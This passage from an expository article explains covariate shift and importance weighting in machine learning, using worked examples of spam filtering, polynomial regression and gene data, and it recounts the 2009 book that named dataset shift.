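The sum is twice the importance-weighted loss on the training cases. It always uses the full ratio, whatever value of λ the analyst used to fit the model, because it is meant to estimate the test loss. On its own it gives too low an estimate, since the analyst chose θ̂_w to fit these same cases. The term 2 tr(K H⁻¹) corrects for this. H is the average weighted second derivative of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises away from its minimum. K measures how much the slope of the loss varies from case to case, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If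 there is no shift and the model is correct, K equals H, so the correction is twice the number of parameters and the formula reduces to Akaike's information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between models. Dividing IC_w by 2n gives an estimate of the expected test loss whose bias shrinks faster than 1/n.

The analyst computes IC_w for a range of λ and chooses the λ that gives the lowest IC_w. The same procedure can compare different models, each with its own λ. The theory assumes that both input densities are known or already well estimated. Estimating their ratio from data is a separate problem.

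Kanamori and Shimodaira demonstrated the method with polynomial regression, which Shimodaira had also used for the examples and simulations in the 2000 paper. They generated 100 cases from y = −x + x³ plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The training inputs were normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and the test inputs were normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. They fitted a straight line, which cannot follow the cubic curve over the whole range.

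The ordinary and weighted lines were very different. With unlimited data, the ordinary line would have a slope of +0.5 and the weighted line −0.73, although P(y|x) is the same in training and test. Most test inputs fall where the curve goes down, while many training inputs lie further to the right, where it goes up. The largest weights are at about x = −0.28, to the left of the test mean, because training inputs become scarce there. As a check, Kanamori and Shimodaira drew 100 new cases from the test distribution and fitted an ordinary line to them. This line closely resembled the weighted line from the original training data.

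As λ rose from 0 to 1, the first term of the criterion fell and the correction grew. The total was lowest at λ = 0.56. With unlimited data, the mean squared test error would be 0.293 for the ordinary line, 0.096 for the line with λ = 0.56 and 0.094 for the fully weighted line. Noise accounts for 0.09 of each figure. Compared with full weighting, λ = 0.56 therefore adds almost no bias and raises the effective sample size of 100 cases from about 42 to about 58.

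Statisticians still use these tempered weights. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) applies them to least squares and describes the same trade-off, in which a larger λ corrects more of the shift but risks greater variance.

### Is weighting necessary?

If a correct model needs no weights, an analyst could respond to covariate shift by looking for a better model. Storkey argues in the opening chapter of the 2009 volume that weighting brings "a computational benefit rather than a fundamental modeling benefit". The best prediction at a given x depends on P(y|x), which covariate shift does not change. When weighting improves a straight-line fit, he says, the analyst has in effect replaced a model of all the data with a model of the region where the test inputs fall.

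Storkey compares this with a model that joins many local lines together. Such a model can fit the training and test regions at once, so it does not need weights, but the analyst spends effort on lines that no test prediction will use. With weighting, a simpler model is enough, and Storkey accepts that this can be worthwhile if modelling effort is fixed.

His other example is the Gaussian process, a flexible regression method that defines a probability distribution over possible curves. Adding an input without its target does not change the method's predictions. A change in P(x) is therefore no reason to treat the training cases differently, and giving any of them less weight would only make the predictions less certain.

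The x² example supports Storkey's account of where the gain comes from. Weighting only moved some of the line's error from x = 2 to x = 1, while replacing x with x² removed the error altogether. But an analyst who does not know the true relation has to choose a model by comparing candidates, and Sugiyama argues at the end of the volume that this comparison needs weights.

In his closing comment, which he wrote without seeing Storkey's or the other contributors', Sugiyama answers the general criticism that a complex enough model makes weighting unnecessary. A model that is too complex has a very large variance, so analysts need to choose one of moderate complexity, usually by estimating each candidate's error on new cases. Under covariate shift, the standard estimates are heavily biased for misspecified models, which are among the candidates the analyst has to rule out.

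In the table above, the unweighted line has an error of 0.20 on held-out cases from the training distribution and the weighted line 0.29, so an analyst would choose the unweighted line. On the test distribution, however, its error is 0.60, against 0.33 for the weighted line. Ordinary cross-validation repeatedly holds out part of the training data and averages the errors on it. To correct the problem, Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, multiplied each held-out error by its importance weight. They proved that the result is an almost unbiased estimate of the test error.

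Calling the weights "indispensable" is still too strong if the correct model is among the candidates and the sample is large. The model y = bx² has no error at any input, so ordinary cross-validation would also select it. Weights matter for the choice when every candidate is wrong, or when the sample is too small to fit the correct one reliably. In small samples, however, the weighted error estimate is noisy, because it too relies on a few cases with large weights.

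In his own comment, Shimodaira agrees that analysts should ignore covariate shift when estimating a correct model, and that finding a better model is the right aim in principle. But he says good models with a modest number of parameters are hard to find, except in very simple applications. By then he was working on evolutionary trees, where biologists were collecting DNA data faster than they could improve their models, so the models' errors were always easy to detect from the data. He also notes that practitioners often prefer parametric models because they want to interpret them.

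Shimodaira adds that importance weighting was not the main contribution of the 2000 paper. He focused on the information criterion, which improves the estimates by changing the weights, and on extending these arguments to Bayesian prediction. He left the subject partly because he lacked a good application for it.

Arthur Gretton, who worked on methods for estimating the weights, reports findings consistent with both sides. With plenty of data and careful cross-validation, he and his colleagues found that weighting made a fairly small difference and did not always improve results. It helped more when they deliberately used a simpler model than cross-validation suggested. Researchers may do this because a simple model is easier to interpret, or because they have too few cases to choose a complex one safely. He gives the example of brain-imaging studies, where linear classifiers are popular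 for these reasons.

### Results since 2023

Shimodaira proved that a correct model needs no weights, but his proof covered only very large samples and compared ordinary maximum likelihood only with weighted versions of it. It did not show whether the result holds for samples of realistic size, or whether a different kind of method could do better. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) addressed both questions for a broad class of correct parametric models, including linear and logistic regression.

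They proved that, once n passes a certain threshold, the excess test loss of ordinary maximum likelihood is at most of the order of

tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n,

apart from logarithmic factors. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices for the training and test inputs, which measure how precisely each kind of data determines the parameters. They also proved a matching lower bound, which means that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. This covers methods that use the test inputs, so even perfect knowledge of the density ratio would bring little gain.

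The formula also shows that a shift can make an estimate less precise even when weighting is useless. For y = bx², the Fisher information is proportional to the average of x⁴, which is 2.0 in training and 8.4 at test time. The ratio is 4.2, compared with 1 when there is no shift, so 100 training cases give about as much information as 24 cases from the test distribution. The analyst could reduce this loss by collecting training cases at more informative inputs. If all of them had x = 2, the ratio would be 8.4/16, or about 0.5, and the estimate would be more precise than one from the same number of test cases. Weighting would then be impossible, because training would contain no cases at x = 0 or x = 1. An analyst who is sure of the form y = bx² does not need those cases, but cannot check the form at x = 1 without them.

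Ge and colleagues suggest that their result matters for modern machine learning because very large models can represent almost any relation, and so are approximately correct. Their theorem gives this argument limited support, because the threshold for n depends on the number of parameters, and a very large model may have more parameters than training cases. They also cite work by Ma and others (2023) on nonparametric regression, where the model is a rich space of functions rather than a fixed list of parameters. In that setting, unweighted fitting can be provably suboptimal even when the space contains the true function. When data are limited, a model flexible enough to be correct may still have to compromise between regions.

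For misspecified models, Ge and colleagues confirm that ordinary maximum likelihood is no longer the best choice. They bound the error of the weighted estimate in finite samples and show that, under certain worst-case forms of misspecification, no method does better by more than a constant factor. This result requires the density ratio to have an upper bound.

That condition can fail in simple cases. In the cubic-curve experiment, the ratio has an upper limit because the test inputs are less spread out than the training inputs. Swapping the two distributions makes the ratio grow without limit away from the centre and gives the weights infinite variance. Overlap still holds, but the weighted average can be extremely unstable. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) estimates such ratios and uses the estimates as weights. It also cites 2025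 analyses of importance-weighted learning by Fan and others and by Liu and Guo.

Another recent paper, *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026), bases the ratio on a summary of x that keeps the information needed to predict y. Suppose that training and test data differ mainly in the type of form used to record each case, and the form has no connection with y once the other inputs are known. Weights based on all of x will vary with the type of form, which adds variance without removing bias, while weights based on the summary will not. The paper proves that, for a fixed summary and a fixed parametric family that uses it, weights based on the summary never give a larger leading term in the expected test loss than weights based on all of x, and give a strictly smaller one under a further condition. The proof allows the family to be misspecified but assumes that a suitable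 summary is given, so the analyst must already know which differences between training and test inputs are irrelevant to y.

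## A spam filter trained on other people's mail

Shimodaira's theory assumes that the analyst knows how common each input is in training and in use. A company that builds a spam filter doesn't know this. It can get mail already labelled as spam or legitimate from public collections. It also has the unlabelled messages in a new customer's inbox, which may look quite different from the public mail. Between 2004 and 2009, machine-learning researchers developed ways to estimate importance weights from two such sets of data, and tested how much the weights help.

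Here x is the content of a message and y is its label. Covariate shift requires that a message with given content is equally likely to be spam in the public collection and in the inbox. This is only roughly true of email, since one person's spam can be a newsletter that someone else signed up for. Weights that depend on x can correct only for the inbox containing a different mix of messages, not for such disagreements.

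### Which classifiers does selection affect?

Zadrozny asked which standard classifiers go wrong when selection into the training sample depends only on x. She lists the case where selection depends on y, but sets it aside. In the volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Storkey mistakenly describes her paper as focusing on that case.

She called a classifier "local" if, with unlimited data, its output depends only on P(y|x), and "global" if it also depends on P(x). Logistic regression is local in her scheme and naive Bayes is global, which fits their results on the Adult dataset. She also classified two other popular methods:

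- A decision tree divides the cases by one feature at a time, choosing the split that best separates the labels. Selection on x leaves P(y|x) unchanged for the full set of features, but it can change the relation between y and any single feature. Zadrozny therefore called decision trees global.
- A support vector machine looks for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the two classes. The "hard-margin" version requires every training case to be on the correct side, so it doesn't matter how many cases lie in each region, and Zadrozny called it local. The "soft-margin" version allows errors and adds up a penalty for them. Selection changes how many errors each region contributes, which can move the boundary, so she called this version global.

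On the Adult data, the soft-margin support vector machine behaved as Zadrozny predicted. Its error fell as the biased sample grew, but the gap between biased and unbiased training did not close. The decision-tree program C4.5 did surprisingly well. She suggested that selection distorts which splits the tree chooses but not the label proportions in its final groups.

Fan, Davidson and colleagues, including Zadrozny, revised this scheme in *An Improved Categorization of Classifier's Sensitivity on Sample Selection Bias*. They argue that no method is always local or always global, because its sensitivity to selection depends on whether its family of models contains the true relation between features and label, as in Shimodaira's theory. They generated data in which one feature determined the label and another determined selection. Naive Bayes can represent this relation between features and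 label exactly, and selection did not harm it.

Their test on real text is less convincing. They trained classifiers on older messages to tell which of two internet newsgroups a message came from, then tested them on newer ones. The word "Waco", for instance, was common in the older messages about guns but not in the newer ones. For comparison, they also split the messages at random. Fan and colleagues conclude that the shift harmed both logistic regression and support vector machines on three of the six pairs of newsgroups. Their results show this for support vector machines, whose error rose from 18.4% to 21.4% on the pair about the Middle East and guns. The error of logistic regression rose by only 0.15 percentage points on that pair and fell slightly on the other two.

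They also argue that the shift must depend only on x, because each newsgroup's share of the messages was the same in training and test. This does not follow, because a word could move from one newsgroup to the other without changing either group's share, and P(y|x) would then change. Their derivation replaces P(y|x,s=1) with P(y|x), which assumes the conclusion.

In a chapter of the 2009 volume, Matthias Hein shows how badly a simple model can fail even when P(y|x) stays the same. His inputs lie on a board of four squares, and diagonally opposite squares have the same label. In training, two neighbouring squares with different labels each contain 40% of the cases, and the other two each contain 10%. A straight line between the two crowded squares classifies 80% of the cases correctly but gets both of the other squares wrong. At test time, one of those misclassified squares contains 70% of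 the cases, so the same line gets at least 70% wrong.

With 200 training cases, a linear support vector machine had an average error of 29% on the training distribution and 72% on the test distribution, much worse than guessing. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which can draw curved boundaries, had errors of 5% and 8%. Hein concludes that weighting matters most for models that are too simple to fit every region.

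### Correcting the filter and its test

If selection depends only on x, the weight for a training case is P(s=1)/P(s=1|x). Zadrozny suggests estimating P(s=1|x) by training a classifier to predict s from x. This requires a sample from the whole population, including unselected cases, but the cases don't need labels. She then recommends rejection sampling, which means keeping each training case with a probability proportional to its weight and training any ordinary classifier on the cases kept.

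She demonstrated the weights on records of gifts to a charity. The average gift was 15.62. She gave donors in the lower income groups a 30% chance of entering the sample and those in the higher groups a 90% chance. The overall chance was 60%, so a lower-income donor had a weight of 2 and a higher-income donor a weight of 0.67. Since richer people gave more, the unweighted averages were consistently too high. Over 1,000 random selections, the weighted averages had a mean of 15.62, although they varied slightly more than the unweighted ones.

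Zadrozny considers the correction more important for testing a classifier than for training it. Some classifiers learn the right relation from a biased sample, but the average error on a biased test set is wrong for all of them. A filter might make few mistakes on mailing-list messages and many on invoices. If the public collection consists mostly of mailing-list messages, the filter's measured error will be lower than its error on an inbox full of invoices, however the company trained it.

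### When selection leaves the best classifier unchanged

A filter can give the right answers even when selection depends on y as well as x. Suppose a mail provider trains its filter on messages that users report, and users report spam more readily than legitimate mail with similar content. The training data then overstate the probability of spam. But if a certain kind of message is nearly always spam, correcting that probability would still leave it above one half, so the filter is right to label such messages as spam.

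Hein worked out exactly when this holds. He compares the Bayes classifiers of the two distributions. A Bayes classifier predicts the more probable label at every x, and no rule has a lower error rate. Let η(x) be the probability of spam minus the probability of legitimate mail at x. The selection index measures how strongly selection favours spam at x:

I(x) = [P(s=1|spam,x) − P(s=1|legitimate,x)] / [P(s=1|spam,x) + P(s=1|legitimate,x)].

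If both kinds of mail have some chance of selection at every x, then

η_test(x) = [η_train(x) − I(x)] / [1 − I(x) η_train(x)].

The two Bayes classifiers agree at x if selection favours the label that is less common in training, or if it favours the more common one by no more than that label's lead, |η_train(x)|. If selection depends only on x, I(x) is zero and the classifiers agree everywhere.

Suppose 80% of the reported messages with certain content are spam, so η_train is 0.6. If users are three times as likely to report spam as legitimate mail with this content, I is 0.5 and η_test is 0.14. The true probability of spam is then 57%, so "spam" is still the better prediction. If users are five times as likely to report spam, the true probability is 44%, and the filter should let these messages through.

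Hein also shows that a small bias can do only limited damage. If |I(x)| never exceeds δ, the extra error from using the training distribution's Bayes classifier is at most δ times the share of test cases for which |η_train| is below δ. Suppose users are at most one and a half times as likely to report one kind of mail as the other, so δ = 0.2. If the training data give a spam probability between 40% and 60% for 5% of the inbox, the extra error is at most one percentage point.

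This result applies to a filter that treats both mistakes as equally bad. Losing a real message is usually worse than seeing an unwanted one, so a cautious filter might block a message only if it is at least 95% likely to be spam. If users are three times as likely to report spam as legitimate mail, a message that appears 95% likely to be spam is actually 86% likely. The filter would block such messages even though about one in seven would be legitimate.

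When selection does depend on y, weighting by P_test(x)/P_train(x) may not help. It gives the largest weights to kinds of message that rarely entered the sample, and Hein shows that unlabelled data provide the least assurance about the labels of those messages. He calls this an "apparent contradiction" and leaves it to future work. In his experiment with artificial data of this type, an unweighted method had an error of 7.3% and a weighted one 7.4%. Another version, which discarded training labels that selection might have reversed and fitted its predictions to the clusters in the test data, had an error of 5.3%.

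### Why dividing two estimated densities works badly

In another chapter of the volume, Gretton, Smola and colleagues give three reasons to avoid the obvious way of finding importance weights, which is to estimate P_train(x) from the public mail and P_test(x) from the inbox, then divide the second by the first.

The weight for a type of message is its share of the inbox divided by its share of the public mail, so a small error in the denominator can produce a very large weight. Suppose a type makes up 0.4% of the inbox and 0.2% of the public mail, so its correct weight is 2. If the company estimates its share of the public mail as 0.04%, the weight becomes 10. The same error of 0.16 percentage points would hardly matter for a type that makes up 20% of the public mail.

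They also argue that estimating two distributions is unnecessary if the analyst needs only their ratio. A filter may use thousands of words as features, and the number of cases needed for a good density estimate rises steeply with the number of features. The ratio can be much simpler, because the probabilities for a group of words cancel if the group is equally common in both sets and unrelated to the other words.

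Finally, as Shimodaira had shown, even the exact ratio may not give the best weights when the sample is small.

Density estimation can work well when there are few features. Sugiyama and colleagues tried it on artificial problems with one and two inputs and got results only slightly worse than with the true densities.

### Three ways to estimate the weights directly

Suppose the filter records only whether a message contains the word "invoice", which appears in 10% of the public messages and 40% of the inbox. The correct weight is 0.4/0.1 = 4 for public messages with the word and 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.67 for those without it. All three methods below give these weights in this case, and none of them requires estimating each density separately when there are many features.

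**Kernel mean matching.** Huang, Smola and colleagues (2007), in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, chose weights that make the average training case resemble the average test case. With "invoice" as the only feature, this means finding weights that raise the word's share of the public mail from 10% to 40% while keeping the average weight at 1. To match whole distributions, the method uses a kernel k(x,x′), a measure of similarity between two inputs. A kernel corresponds to a long list of features Φ(x), possibly infinitely many, which the analyst never has to write down. The method has four steps:

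1. Choose a kernel, such as the Gaussian kernel, which is 1 for identical messages and falls towards 0 as they become less alike.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair of training messages, and of every training message to every inbox message.
3. Find the weights βᵢ that minimise the distance between the two averages, ‖(1/n) Σ βᵢ Φ(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ Φ(x′ⱼ)‖, where the n training messages are xᵢ and the m inbox messages are x′ⱼ. Each weight must lie between 0 and an upper limit B, and their average must be close to 1.
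4. Multiply each training message's loss by its weight and train the spam filter.

The squared distance in step 3 depends only on the weights and the similarities from step 2. It falls when a training message that resembles many inbox messages gets more weight, and rises when several similar training messages all get large weights. Minimising it is a quadratic programme, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve reliably.

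With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, the solution is the exact density ratio, because two different distributions never have the same average Φ. For finite samples, Gretton and colleagues prove an upper bound on the matching error that grows with B²/n + 1/m, where B is now the largest true ratio. If that ratio is 10, the term for 1,000 training messages is as large as the term for 10 inbox messages. The method avoids estimating densities, but it still needs a lot of data when the two distributions differ greatly.

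**A classifier for the source of each message.** In the next chapter of the volume, Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer turn the estimation of weights into a classification problem. The company pools the public messages and the inbox messages, ignores whether they are spam, and trains a classifier to predict which set each message came from. Let r(x) be the probability that a message with content x came from the inbox. With n public messages and m inbox messages, Bayes' rule gives

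r(x) = m P_test(x) / [m P_test(x) + n P_train(x)].

Dividing r(x) by 1 − r(x) removes the denominator and leaves (m/n) P_test(x)/P_train(x). The importance weight is therefore

w(x) = (n/m) × r(x)/[1 − r(x)].

Suppose there are 1,000 public messages and 2,000 inbox messages. The word "invoice" appears in 100 of the public messages and 800 of the inbox messages, so a good classifier gives r = 800/900 ≈ 0.89 for a message that contains it. The odds are 8 to 1, and multiplying by 1,000/2,000 gives a weight of 4, as before.

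The classifier has to produce accurate probabilities, especially near 1. With these sample sizes, raising r from 0.98 to 0.99 roughly doubles the weight, from 24.5 to 49.5. If the classifier could tell the two sets apart perfectly, r would be close to 0 for every public message, and the weights would contain no useful information.

Bickel and his co-authors go further by estimating the weights and the spam filter in a single optimisation problem. They show that this problem is convex for some types of model, so a search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally the best.

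**KLIEP.** Sugiyama and another group of co-authors introduced the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure in 2007. It represents the weight as a sum of bumps, w(x) = Σ αₗ k(x,cₗ), where k is a Gaussian kernel, the centres cₗ are inputs from the test sample and the coefficients αₗ cannot be negative. If the weights are correct, w(x)P_train(x) equals P_test(x). KLIEP minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which is

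E_test[log P_test(x)/(w(x)P_train(x))] = constant − E_test[log w(x)].

The analyst therefore chooses the coefficients that maximise the average of log w(x) over the inbox messages, subject to the condition that w(x) averages 1 over the public messages. Otherwise, the analyst could increase every weight without limit. In the "invoice" example, the analyst maximises 0.4 log a + 0.6 log b subject to 0.1a + 0.9b = 1, and the solution is again a = 4 and b = 0.67.

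If the bumps are very narrow, the weights reflect chance features of the sample, while very wide bumps make the weights miss real differences between the two sets. KLIEP can choose the width by cross-validation, keeping the one that gives the highest average log w(x) on inbox messages left out of the fit. Kernel mean matching had no comparable procedure in 2009. Gretton and colleagues reused the kernel width of the classifier they were training, and they cite a comparison by Sugiyama's group in which a poor choice of width made results worse.

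### The nine inboxes

Bickel and his co-authors tested their method by training spam filters on 1,000 labelled emails from public sources and applying them to nine people's inboxes. They used unlabelled messages from each inbox to estimate the weights. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a filter gives a randomly chosen spam message a higher spam score than a randomly chosen legitimate one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

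A filter that ignored the shift already had an average AUC of 0.994. With the largest samples of inbox mail, the new method reduced the remaining error, 1 − AUC, by about 30%. Weights calculated as the ratio of two kernel density estimates did not improve on the unweighted filter.

Weighting reduced the share of message pairs that the filter ranked wrongly from about 6 in 1,000 to about 4. That gain could matter to a provider that handles millions of messages, but the low error without weighting shows that the public mail was already a good guide to these inboxes. The AUC measures only how a filter ranks messages, so it does not show whether the company could choose a suitable cut-off for blocking mail in an inbox without labels.

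### Choosing a model without test labels

A company also has to decide how complex its filter should be and how strongly to weight the training messages. It can make both choices with importance-weighted cross-validation, which multiplies the error on each held-out message by that message's importance weight. In the simplest version, the company leaves out one message at a time. The fitted model does not depend on the message left out, so the weighted loss on that message has the same expected value as the model's loss on a test message. Averaging over all n messages gives an unbiased estimate of the expected test loss of a model trained on n − 1 messages.

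This argument holds for any model, fitting method and loss function. Sugiyama and colleagues could therefore estimate the proportion of wrong classifications directly, whereas Shimodaira's information criterion compares likelihood models. In one simulation, they fitted a straight line to 150 points from a curve, with most test inputs to the right of the training inputs. They raised the weights to a power λ, as Shimodaira had, and let each type of cross-validation choose λ. Over 1,000 repetitions, the mean test error was 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 with the weighted version. Choosing the best λ in each repetition, which requires the test labels, gave 0.069.

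They then applied the method to brain–computer interfaces, which let people control a device through electrical signals recorded from the scalp. The computer has to tell, for instance, whether a person is preparing to move the left or right hand. The signals change between sessions, so a classifier trained in one session may do worse in the next. The researchers had 14 datasets from five people, each with only two to six features. They treated both input densities as normal, estimated the test density from unlabelled signals in the first half of a new session, and measured errors in the second half.

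| | Mean error over the 14 datasets |
|---|---|
| No weights | 19.6% |
| λ chosen by ordinary cross-validation | 19.1% |
| λ chosen by importance-weighted cross-validation | 18.9% |
| Best λ, chosen with the test labels | 18.2% |

Compared with using no weights, the full method reduced the error in five datasets, increased it in one and made no difference in eight. The largest reduction was from 22.5% to 17.5%. The full method beat ordinary cross-validation in three datasets, by at most 1.3 percentage points, and never did worse. Most of the average gain therefore came from using weights to fit the classifier rather than to choose λ.

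Sugiyama and colleagues observe that, for any one person, weighting tended to help more in sessions where the inputs had changed more. This did not hold across people. In the dataset with the largest measured change, both types of cross-validation chose λ = 0 (no weights), and the error was 21.3%. Even the best λ would have reduced it only to 20.0%. One possible explanation is that the relation between the signals and the intended movement had changed too, which these weights can't correct.

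### Mixed results on other data

Gretton and colleagues tested kernel mean matching more widely, in 18 comparisons that each paired a public dataset with an artificial selection rule. They chose their models' settings by cross-validation. They reported that the method improved on unweighted training in five comparisons, made results worse in four and made little difference in the other nine. It cut the error from 15% to 8% in distinguishing handwritten 3s from 9s, but raised it from 27% to 33% on a small medical dataset.

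They also tried the exact weights, which they could calculate because they had designed the selection rules. These gave mixed results too, and raised the error on the same medical dataset to 32%. Poor estimates of the weights therefore can't be the only reason for the disappointing results. As in the UK Biobank example, flexible models often have little bias for the weights to remove.

Huang and colleagues had reported much better results, with improvements in every case. The 2009 chapter, which shares most of its authors with the earlier paper, attributes the difference to the settings in the earlier experiments, which produced models too simple for the data. Weighting helps most with such models. This explanation agrees with Hein's example of the board of four squares, and it is the basis of Gretton's remark that weighting gained little after careful tuning.

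Medical researchers often have too few patients to tune a classifier carefully. In one experiment, the group used a linear classifier to distinguish tumours from normal tissue in 102 samples, each with measurements of 12,600 genes. They made normal samples much more likely than tumours to enter the training set. Kernel mean matching reduced the error from 40% to 8%, even though selection depended on the label y, which violates the method's assumption. A plausible reason is that the gene measurements x almost determine y, so selecting on y is nearly the same as selecting on x.

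The group also trained classifiers on one laboratory's samples and tested them on another's, a real shift that nobody had designed.

| Cancer | Trained on data from | Tested on data from | Error without weights | Error with kernel mean matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | Gruvberger | West | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Breast | West | Gruvberger | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Prostate | Dhanasekaran | Welsh | 3% | 9% |
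| Prostate | Welsh | Dhanasekaran | 26% | 17% |

Weighting helped in two cases and tripled the error in another. A hospital without labels from its own laboratory could not directly tell which result to expect.

Liu and Ziebart (2014) note in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* that weighting suffers from large estimation errors when labelled data are limited and selection is strong. They instead propose a minimax classifier, which minimises the worst-case loss. Researchers have continued to work on the weights themselves into 2026, with methods for unbounded ratios and for weights based on a summary of x.

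## The 2006 workshop and the 2009 book that named dataset shift

Several of the researchers who developed these weighting methods met in Whistler, Canada, on 9 December 2006, at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS). Their subject did not yet have an agreed name. *Learning when test and training inputs have different distributions*, by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, announced a workshop on the case in which P(x) changes between training and test but P(y|x) stays the same. Their example was experimental design, where researchers plan the training inputs, which may therefore be very different from the inputs that arise later. The organisers wanted to find out when it helps to deal with this difference explicitly, and how best to do it.

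One attendee published an account a month later, *Learning when test and train inputs have different distributions* (2007). The writer was interested in domain adaptation, which uses labelled data from one source, such as newspapers, to make predictions about another, such as medical journals. They thought the workshop was about the same problem under a different name. In the problems they had met, both P(x) and P(y|x) changed. Shai Ben-David had also argued that assuming a constant P(y|x) implies almost nothing on its own. The writer thought the theory was progressing but found the practical results unconvincing, because most came from unrealistic datasets. This is a fair criticism of much of the early evidence, including Gretton's 18 comparisons, which all used artificial selection rules.

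The workshop led to the book *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, which MIT Press published in 2009. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) describes it as the first collection on the subject and the first publication to use the term "dataset shift". The term covered any difference between the joint distributions of training and test data, but most of the book is about covariate shift. Five of its ten research chapters form a part called "Algorithms for Covariate Shift", which takes up more than half of the main text, and six chapters have "covariate shift" in their titles. Four of the five algorithm chapters deal strictly with a change in P(x). The fifth, by Globerson and colleagues, is about an opponent who deletes features.

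In the preface, Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues name three recurrent themes:

- How does the complexity of a model affect its behaviour under shift, and are correct or sufficiently rich models unaffected? Storkey and Sugiyama disagreed about this when they discussed the need for weights.
- Can analysts find a projection of the data, a reduced description of each input, that makes training and test data more alike but still predicts the target?
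- Can new forms of weighted likelihood and cross-validation cope with covariate shift?

The search for projections is the topic closest to feature reliance, because a projection keeps some information about each input and discards the rest. Ben-David and the philosopher David Corfield both discuss it. The algorithm chapters are mostly about how much weight to give each training case.

The complexity of a model can affect which kind of shift the analyst seems to face. In his chapter, Lars Kai Hansen generated data from the curve sin(x)/x plus noise and fitted straight lines to the data. When the inputs moved to a new region, the curve stayed the same, so this was covariate shift. But the best straight line was different there, so the relation between x and y seemed to have changed to an analyst who used only straight lines.

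Hansen had 1,000 old cases centred on x = 1.5 and ten new ones. He compared a method that ignored the old cases with one that assumed the line for the new cases would be close to the line for the old ones. Using the old cases reduced the error in all 50 repetitions when the new inputs were centred on x = 3, but ignoring them worked as well or better when the new inputs were centred on x = 4.5.

### Storkey's six kinds of shift

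In the opening chapter, Storkey classifies shifts by how the data arise. He draws a causal graph for each kind, with arrows from causes to effects, and marks what changes between the training and test data.

| Kind of shift | Causal graph | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple covariate shift | x causes y | How common each input is |
| Prior probability shift | y causes x | How common each target value is |
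| Sample selection bias | x causes y, and both affect selection s | Training includes only cases with s = 1 |
| Imbalanced data | y alone affects selection s | The analyst deliberately discards cases from common classes |
| Domain shift | A hidden x₀ causes y and also determines the recorded x | How x₀ is converted into x |
| Source component shift | The source of a case affects x and y | The share of cases from each source |

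The smoking ban is Storkey's example of simple covariate shift, where importance weights can help if the model is misspecified. Storkey adds that some popular methods are not pure models of P(y|x). In the usual probabilistic interpretation of a support vector machine, adding an input without its target changes the function the method optimises, so the predictions depend partly on where the inputs lie.

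One of Storkey's examples of sample selection bias is measuring the speeds of cars as they pass a fixed point on a motorway. Fast cars are more likely to pass in any given period. If half the cars on the road travel at 60 km/h and half at 120, two-thirds of those that pass will be fast, and the measured average will be 100 km/h instead of 90. The analyst can correct this by weighting each car by one divided by its speed, because they know that the chance of selection is proportional to speed. When the analyst doesn't know how selection depends on the target, he points to Heckman's approach, which models selection and the target together.

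Storkey also counts regression to the mean as sample selection bias. Suppose officials introduce a health programme in the districts with the highest rates of an illness. The rates there will probably fall the next year even if the programme does nothing, because chance had raised some of them.

Imbalanced data are common when the event of interest is rare. Suppose 2% of borrowers default on their loans. To save computation, a bank trains its model on every default but only one in 49 of the repaid loans, so each group makes up half of the training data. If the model gives a new borrower an 80% chance of default, the odds are 4 to 1. Dividing the odds by 49 corrects for the discarded loans and gives a chance of about 7.5%.

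Practitioners sometimes skip this correction, and their results can look better without it. According to Storkey, this is because errors on rare cases often matter more. If the bank refuses everyone with an uncorrected probability of default above 50%, it refuses everyone whose true chance of default is above 2%. That policy is right only if a default costs the bank 49 times as much as turning away a good borrower.

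Domain shift occurs when the way of measuring or describing the inputs changes. Inflation changes what a price means, and lighting changes how a colour looks in a photograph. To correct for it, one estimates the conversion between the old scale and the new one. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the median is 0.5 in the training photographs and 0.25 in the new ones. Taking the square root of the new values makes the medians equal. This works if the scenes are similar, but if the new photographs show darker places, it would make them too bright.

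Storkey thinks source component shift may be the most common kind of dataset shift. Suppose a shop buys parts from two factories, and among parts with the same measurements, 2% from one factory and 10% from the other are faulty. If each factory supplies half of these parts, 6% are faulty. If the worse factory's share rises to 90%, 9.2% are faulty. P(y|x) has changed, although each factory's fault rate has stayed the same. If the shop records which factory made each part, adding this to x turns the problem into covariate shift.

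If nobody recorded the sources, the analyst has to infer them. Storkey proposes a method for cases where the training data come from two sources and the test data from only one of them. The analyst estimates the probability that each training case came from the remaining source, then divides the case's noise variance by that probability. A case with a probability of 0.1 gets ten times the usual variance, so it has little influence on the fitted curve. Storkey acknowledges that the search can get stuck at a poor solution and that choosing the number of components is difficult. He also uses the name source component shift when the strengths of several influences change, or when each measurement is an average over several sources.

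The six kinds overlap because some describe what changes and others describe why. For example, discarding repaid loans is selection on y, and it produces prior probability shift. Storkey shows how to rewrite sample selection bias as source component shift by treating cases with the same chance of selection as one source, but he finds this unnatural and prefers to keep the two separate. In source component shift, the causes of the data change, while in sample selection bias, the measurement process changes.

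### A spam filter when the spam rate changes

Storkey's example of prior probability shift is a naive Bayes spam filter. Suppose the word "prize" appears in 40% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail, and the filter uses only this word. Half of the training messages are spam. A training message with the word therefore has a probability of being spam of

0.40 × 0.5 / (0.40 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5) = 0.95.

In the inbox where the company uses the filter, only 10% of messages are spam. If the word is still as common in each kind of mail, the probability is

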